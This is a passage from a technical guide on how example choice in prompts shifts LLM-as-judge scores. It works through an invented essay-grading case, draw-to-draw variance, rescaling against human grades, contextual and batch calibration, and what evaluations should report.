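| Average shift from no examples | – | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Flip rate from no examples | – | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| Average distance from human grade | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
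| Spearman correlation with humans | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Average error, two weakest essays | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Average error, two strongest essays | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The top-only set raises every score by one point, so the flip rate is 100%, but the ranking is the same as without examples. With the bottom-only set, the average score matches the human average exactly, but the ranking is the worst. Essay D gets half the score of essay C, although the humans preferred D. With either set, scores differ from the human grades by 1.5 points on average, so that measure alone would not distinguish a simple shift from a scrambled order.

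With the mixed set, the judge's average score also matches the human average, but the judge scores the weakest essays too high and the strongest too low. These errors cancel in the average, so the test needs to measure errors on weak and strong essays separately.

The results so far come from one draw per set. Here are the average scores for four draws:

| Set | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
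|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-only | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.91 |
| Bottom-only | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.41 |

In the first draw, the top-only set raised the average by one point. Over all four draws, the rise is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +2, so its direction is uncertain. Results from real judges can also vary this much between draws, as the 18-point spread in the video experiment showed.

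### Why more texts can't replace more draws

Suppose a test uses $D$ draws and $N$ texts. The standard error of the average shift is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{DN}}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the effect between draws and $\sigma_r$ is the remaining variation from text to text. Only the second term contains $N$, so adding texts can't shrink the first.

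If $\sigma_d$ is 0.9 and $\sigma_r$ is 1, one draw with 100 texts gives a standard error of 0.906. Using 10,000 texts lowers it only to 0.900. Four draws with 100 texts each lower it to 0.45 and use one twenty-fifth as many calls as the single draw with 10,000 texts.

Anand applied the same algebra to the choice of judge. For six current judges scoring answers to questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.798, no matter how many questions it scored. Anand did not vary the examples, but the same argument applies if each draw of examples is treated as a separate judge.

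### Separating the numeral from the text

To separate the effect of an example's score from that of its text, keep the example texts and their order, and run the test again with the scores removed and with the scores changed. In the invented case, this might give:

| Examples in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Strong essays, labeled 9 | 7.0 |
| The same essays, no scores | 5.5 |
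| The same essays, labeled 5 | 5.0 |

Here the strong texts alone lower the average by 0.5, which suggests contrast. Adding the 9s raises it by 1.5, which suggests assimilation. With only the first two rows, the set would seem to have one moderate effect instead of two opposing ones.

Changing the score on an excellent example essay to 5 could pull the judge's scores toward 5, but it could also suggest strict marking. Testing several altered scores helps separate these effects, because copying should produce more of whichever score is shown.

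This control would also help explain a result from Huang and Zhou. When they showed the judge the three most similar earlier papers with their scores, its average overestimate rose from 2.13 to 2.51 points, and its rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.422 to 0.369. They mainly blame the narrow range of the example scores. Changing only those scores could test this explanation.

### Averaging over draws and orders

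Averaging each text's scores over several draws and orders of examples makes the result steadier, but it can't remove a bias that all the draws share. In the invented case, the four top-only draws average 6.5, still one point above the human average. Repeated scoring with a single prompt corrects even less, because every call contains the same examples.

### Rescaling against human grades

A judge that ranks texts well but uses the scale badly is easier to correct. For the first top-only draw, the best-fitting straight line is

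$$\text{corrected score} = 1.5 \times \text{score} - 5$$

This turns a 5 into 2.5 and a 9 into 8.5, and reduces the average distance from the human grades from 1.5 to about 0.4. A line fitted to the bottom-only scores leaves the distance at about 1.5, because those errors are mostly in the ranking. Both results are optimistic, since each line was fitted to the same essays used to measure the error. A fair test needs separate essays for fitting and checking, or cross-fitting, which repeatedly fits the correction on part of the sample and applies it to the rest.

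Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 methods of correcting judge scores, using four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five datasets. Their preferred method, quantile matching, replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. For example, if 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the score that 30% of human grades are at or below. This cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, while the median Spearman correlation stayed at 0.494.

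The main limit of rescaling is that a correction that never maps a higher score below a lower one can't reverse the order of two texts unless it also uses other information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) included response length, because judges often favour long answers, and found that this improved the ranking.

Rescaling can still matter much for decisions. When GPT-4o-mini rated the conference papers one at a time, it put nearly all of them above the acceptance cutoff. Huang and Zhou moved the cutoff to match the rejection rate implied by the human scores. This raised kappa from 0.004 to 0.112 without changing the ranking. Even then, the judge was right less often than a rule that rejected every paper.

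More flexible corrections need more human grades. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that linear rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 graded items. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a linear correction was the better choice with 100 items, but a flexible one did better on every measure with 1,500. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 items usually gave an error within about 6% of the lowest they reached.

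Even with enough grades, rescaling can fail in several ways:

- It can squeeze scores together at the top. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) corrected judges that were too strict, but raising scores on a scale that ends at 5 left less room between good and excellent work.
- It can be right on average and wrong for a group, such as answers from the judge's own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting many groups at once.
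- It works poorly when the criteria change from item to item. None of the corrections that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric.

A correction also belongs to one prompt. If the examples change, the old line may no longer fit.

Rescaling a judge's scores does not necessarily replace good examples. Mukherjee and colleagues improved a 24-billion-parameter judge of health advice by showing it human-rated examples, and no linear rescaling of the scores from a similar judge without those examples matched the gain. This evidence comes from one model, whose highest correlation with human scores was only 0.184.

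### Contextual calibration for yes/no judges

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced for classifiers, needs no human grades. It keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the item being judged with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased judge should then give "yes" and "no" equal probabilities, so any difference estimates the bias.

Suppose the empty input gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30, and a real answer gives 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing each probability by its value for the empty input, then rescaling so that they sum to 1, gives

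$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.75/0.70}{0.75/0.70 + 0.25/0.30} = \frac{1.071}{1.071 + 0.833} \approx 0.56$$

The verdict is still yes, but only barely. An answer that started at 0.68 would fall to 0.48 and become a no. With two labels, the method moves the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70, so it can correct leniency but can't change which answers the judge prefers.

On a news-topic task with four examples, contextual calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation between example sets from 10.9 to 1.3 points. In a film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction and between 69.1% and 79.4% with it, depending on the empty input used. Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three empty inputs.

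An empty input is riskier when the prompt contains two texts to compare. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", the model leans toward yes because they match, which has nothing to do with the examples. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of a small PaLM 2 model on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. A judge that compares an answer with a reference could have the same problem.

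### Batch calibration

Batch calibration estimates the bias from real items instead. It averages the judge's probabilities over a batch and uses that average in place of the result for the empty input. About ten items without human grades were enough for most of the benefit. Across 13 classification tasks, the method raised the small PaLM 2 model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%.

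This correction can go wrong when a batch contains mostly good answers, because the average yes probability may be high due to the quality of the answers rather than a lenient judge. If 90% deserve a yes and the average yes probability is 0.85, the cutoff moves to 0.85, and a good answer at 0.80 becomes a no. Zhou and colleagues used some human labels to adjust the strength of the correction, which added about one point of accuracy on average.

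Both methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for every label. They also need the verdict to appear at the token position the program reads. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In those cases, a verdict forced from the first token mostly reflected the order of the responses.

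Ahmad and colleagues did not try either method on the acceptance-heavy examples in the video experiment, so it is unknown how much calibration would reduce that inflation.

### What to report

Published evaluations often omit the information needed to check a judge. In Anand's audit of 227 papers that compared systems with LLM judges, 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its exact version, 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% reported whether the evaluation was repeated.

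An evaluation that uses examples should disclose:

- the full text, score and order of every example, and who graded it
- how the researchers chose the examples, and whether every judged text had the same ones
- the number of draws and orders, with the mean and standard deviation of the results (Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws)
- results without examples on the same texts
- agreement with human grades on a separate sample, including the errors at each end of the scale
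- the judge's version and settings, and any correction, with the number of human grades used to fit it

When a test uses several judges, results should be reported separately for each one, because an average could hide shifts in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without other people's responses in the prompt. Adding those responses raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'.

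For the invented mixed set, a minimal statement might read: "We used three examples, one each of weak, middling and strong work, with four draws and one order. The average score was 5.5 (standard deviation between draws 0.41), compared with 6.0 without examples and 5.5 from human graders. In the first draw, the two weakest essays scored 1.0 too high and the two strongest 1.0 too low."
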